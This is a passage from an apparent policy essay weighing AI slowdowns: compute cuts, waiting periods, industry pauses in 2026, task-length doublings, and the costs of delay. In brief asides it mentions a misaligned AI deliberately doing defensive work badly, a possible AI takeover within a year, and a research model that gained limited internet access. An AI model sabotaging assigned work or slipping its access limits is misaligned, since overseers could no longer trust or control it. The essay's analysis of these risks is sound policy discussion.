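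The formula assumes that research continues at full speed during the pause, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

If labour stayed the same and research lost 90% of its computing power, progress would fall to about 35% of its former speed. It would then take 3.6 years, rather than 1.3, to make up for the cut. It may take even longer, because AI now does some of the research and runs on the same machines. Nobody has tested the model on a cut this large, though. Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being limited by a shortage of computing power.

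The end of a pause could also be dangerous. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards would be like one with 36 times the computing power of the last run before the pause. If research slowed to 35% of its former speed, the jump would be less than fourfold. Either way, restoring computing power gradually would be safer.

### Ten doublings

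METR found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, which also suggests there may be little time. Suppose a country needs three years to install air filters and replace insecure industrial equipment. If the trend continued, task length would double ten times in that time, growing 1,024-fold. Public models could already do some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. After ten more doublings they could do tasks that take nearly 14 working years.

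The estimated doubling time seems fairly solid, though the trend may not continue. ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this rate of growth that would shift the dates by only about four months.

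Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises the more serious objection that real work is messier than a test. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, extrapolations of the METR trend give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, AI's performance on real work would trail the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would give defenders even longer. His figures are a good reason not to expect AI to do 14 years of office work unaided by 2029, but they are less reassuring about hacking, where one success can be enough.

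Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If a takeover happened that soon, a three-year programme would finish at least two years too late.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Defenders may still have time to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears, because usually only a few companies have it at first and it takes time to reach criminals. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that limiting who can build or use advanced AI becomes harder as more developers catch up. They want societies to prepare for each ability as it spreads, by making harmful use harder, blocking its effects and repairing the damage. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an ability's first appearance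 and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued in 2025 that governments should use it to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread permanently.

The buffer depends partly on the cost of training. If a model with a new ability costs $100 million to train and the cost falls to a sixth each year, an equally capable model costs about $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two. A group with $1 million would have to wait about 2.6 years. But it wouldn't need to train anything if somebody published an equally capable open-weight model, which in recent years has usually happened within a year. Software companies can repair many flaws within a year, but a city could fit filters in only some of its buildings.

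If only the leading companies slow down, the buffer may get shorter. Suppose open-weight developers are six months behind and the leaders delay their next model by six weeks. If the open-weight developers keep to their schedule, criminals get the ability on the same date as before, and defenders have six weeks less warning. The delay still helps if the danger comes from the leading model itself, or if the open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders and so slow down too.

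Defenders could also work faster by using AI. Some researchers want AI companies to commit a share of their AI labour to defence, for example by having thousands of copies of a new model repair public software before anyone uses that model to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI.

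In Tadepalli's model, diverting labour to defence would also slow the development of more powerful AI. If a company moved a fifth of its research labour to defence and kept the same computing power for experiments, its progress would be about 12% slower. If it moved a fifth of the computing power as well, progress would be 20% slower. A company that feared its rivals would be reluctant to do either, so a commitment to divert resources would probably have to apply to all companies.

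AI labour speeds up only the part of the work that AI can do. Suppose a three-year defensive programme consists of one year of research and two years of manufacturing and installation. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the programme still takes about 25 months, enough time for seven doublings instead of ten. Faster research would help much more with software, though Project Glasswing showed that finding flaws quickly is of limited use while people are slow to fix them. A misaligned AI might also do the defensive work badly on purpose, as Kokotajlo fears.

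### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies started to slow some of their own work. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it had resumed training without live internet access and could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

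Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that the American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

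The AI Futures Project estimated that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay was small because Anthropic's other research continued. Waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply to every new model. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60–90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

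| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days |

Researchers can keep using the previous AI model during each wait, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates in the table come from the same model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm one another. If they are roughly right, a 60-day wait gives defenders about four more months. That would help people repairing software, but it is a small part of a three-year building programme.

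Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had previously described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, but after seeing the 14-day promise he thought 85 was more accurate.

Lifland finds waiting periods promising but would make them longer. He also favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which he thinks more promising than blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The case for such limits depends partly on why progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to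 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

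### Agreed limits

A company that slows down alone worries about its competitors. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, but Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had already opposed slowing down, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Employees had been asking for the means to slow down since July. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, eventually gathered 1,386 signatures and lists developing security measures as one reason to gain time.

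To slow down together, companies need a shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable.

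Others doubt that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public despite his concern about the race. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank regulators, because a bank that ignores its regulator faces serious penalties.

### The cost of delay

Accelerationists object that a slowdown kills people by delaying cures. Even Amodei takes this argument seriously, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by two years would lead to 12 million deaths. That is 0.15% of the world's eight billion people, so the delay would be expected to save more of them than it killed if it cut the chance of everyone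 dying by more than 0.15 percentage points. If AI would have prevented every death, the threshold would be 1.5 percentage points.

Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 0.1% should therefore oppose a two-year delay, since it could lower the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 20% has a good case for delay, but only if the extra time makes AI safer. The harm from a delay also depends on what people stop doing. A 14-day wait wouldn't limit doctors' use of existing models, but a 90% cut in computing power might.

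A second objection, which Buterin shares, is that a delay helps whoever ignores it. If Chinese companies are 6–12 months behind, American companies can delay for weeks or a few months and stay ahead, but a two-year delay would need China's agreement. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, so he wants the United States to pause research at once, as a sign of good faith, and negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures are meant to make cheating harder, but they don't cover a country that builds its own chips in secret.

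wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a temporary pause would become permanent in practice. On this view, AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm and on steadily cheaper chips, and a pause would frighten investors away for a long time. The essay regards never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. But it leaves out algorithms, which on the estimate by Ho and colleagues would keep improving. They would improve more slowly if investors stopped paying for experiments, so the fear isn't baseless. It is a better argument against an indefinite pause than against a 60-day wait.

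### Whether slowing AI helps defence

Slowing AI helps most with defences that people have to manufacture and install. If superintelligence were one year away and filters were three years away, a two-year slowdown would let the filters arrive in time. But the soft pause could harm software defence, because the people repairing software increasingly depend on AI. With 90% less computing power, they could run far fewer copies of a bug-finding model, and Buterin's all-or-nothing design rules out an exemption for them. Criminals would lose computing power too, but the pause wouldn't affect a stolen or open-weight model running on a few home computers.

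Waiting periods and limits on research computing fit the defensive programme better. They delay the next model while leaving existing ones available to hospitals, software maintainers and vaccine researchers. An authority does have to inspect the companies and punish those that cheat, which gives it some of the power that d/acc is meant to spread. But inspecting a few companies with enormous data centres is much less intrusive than watching everyone who might misuse their models.

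For people who expect superintelligence within a few years, slowing AI is part of the case for defence. But it undermines defence when it takes away tools that defenders need, or when governments treat it as a substitute for building defences. If nobody installed filters or replaced insecure equipment during a two-year pause, people would be just as exposed when it ended, while AI algorithms would have improved.
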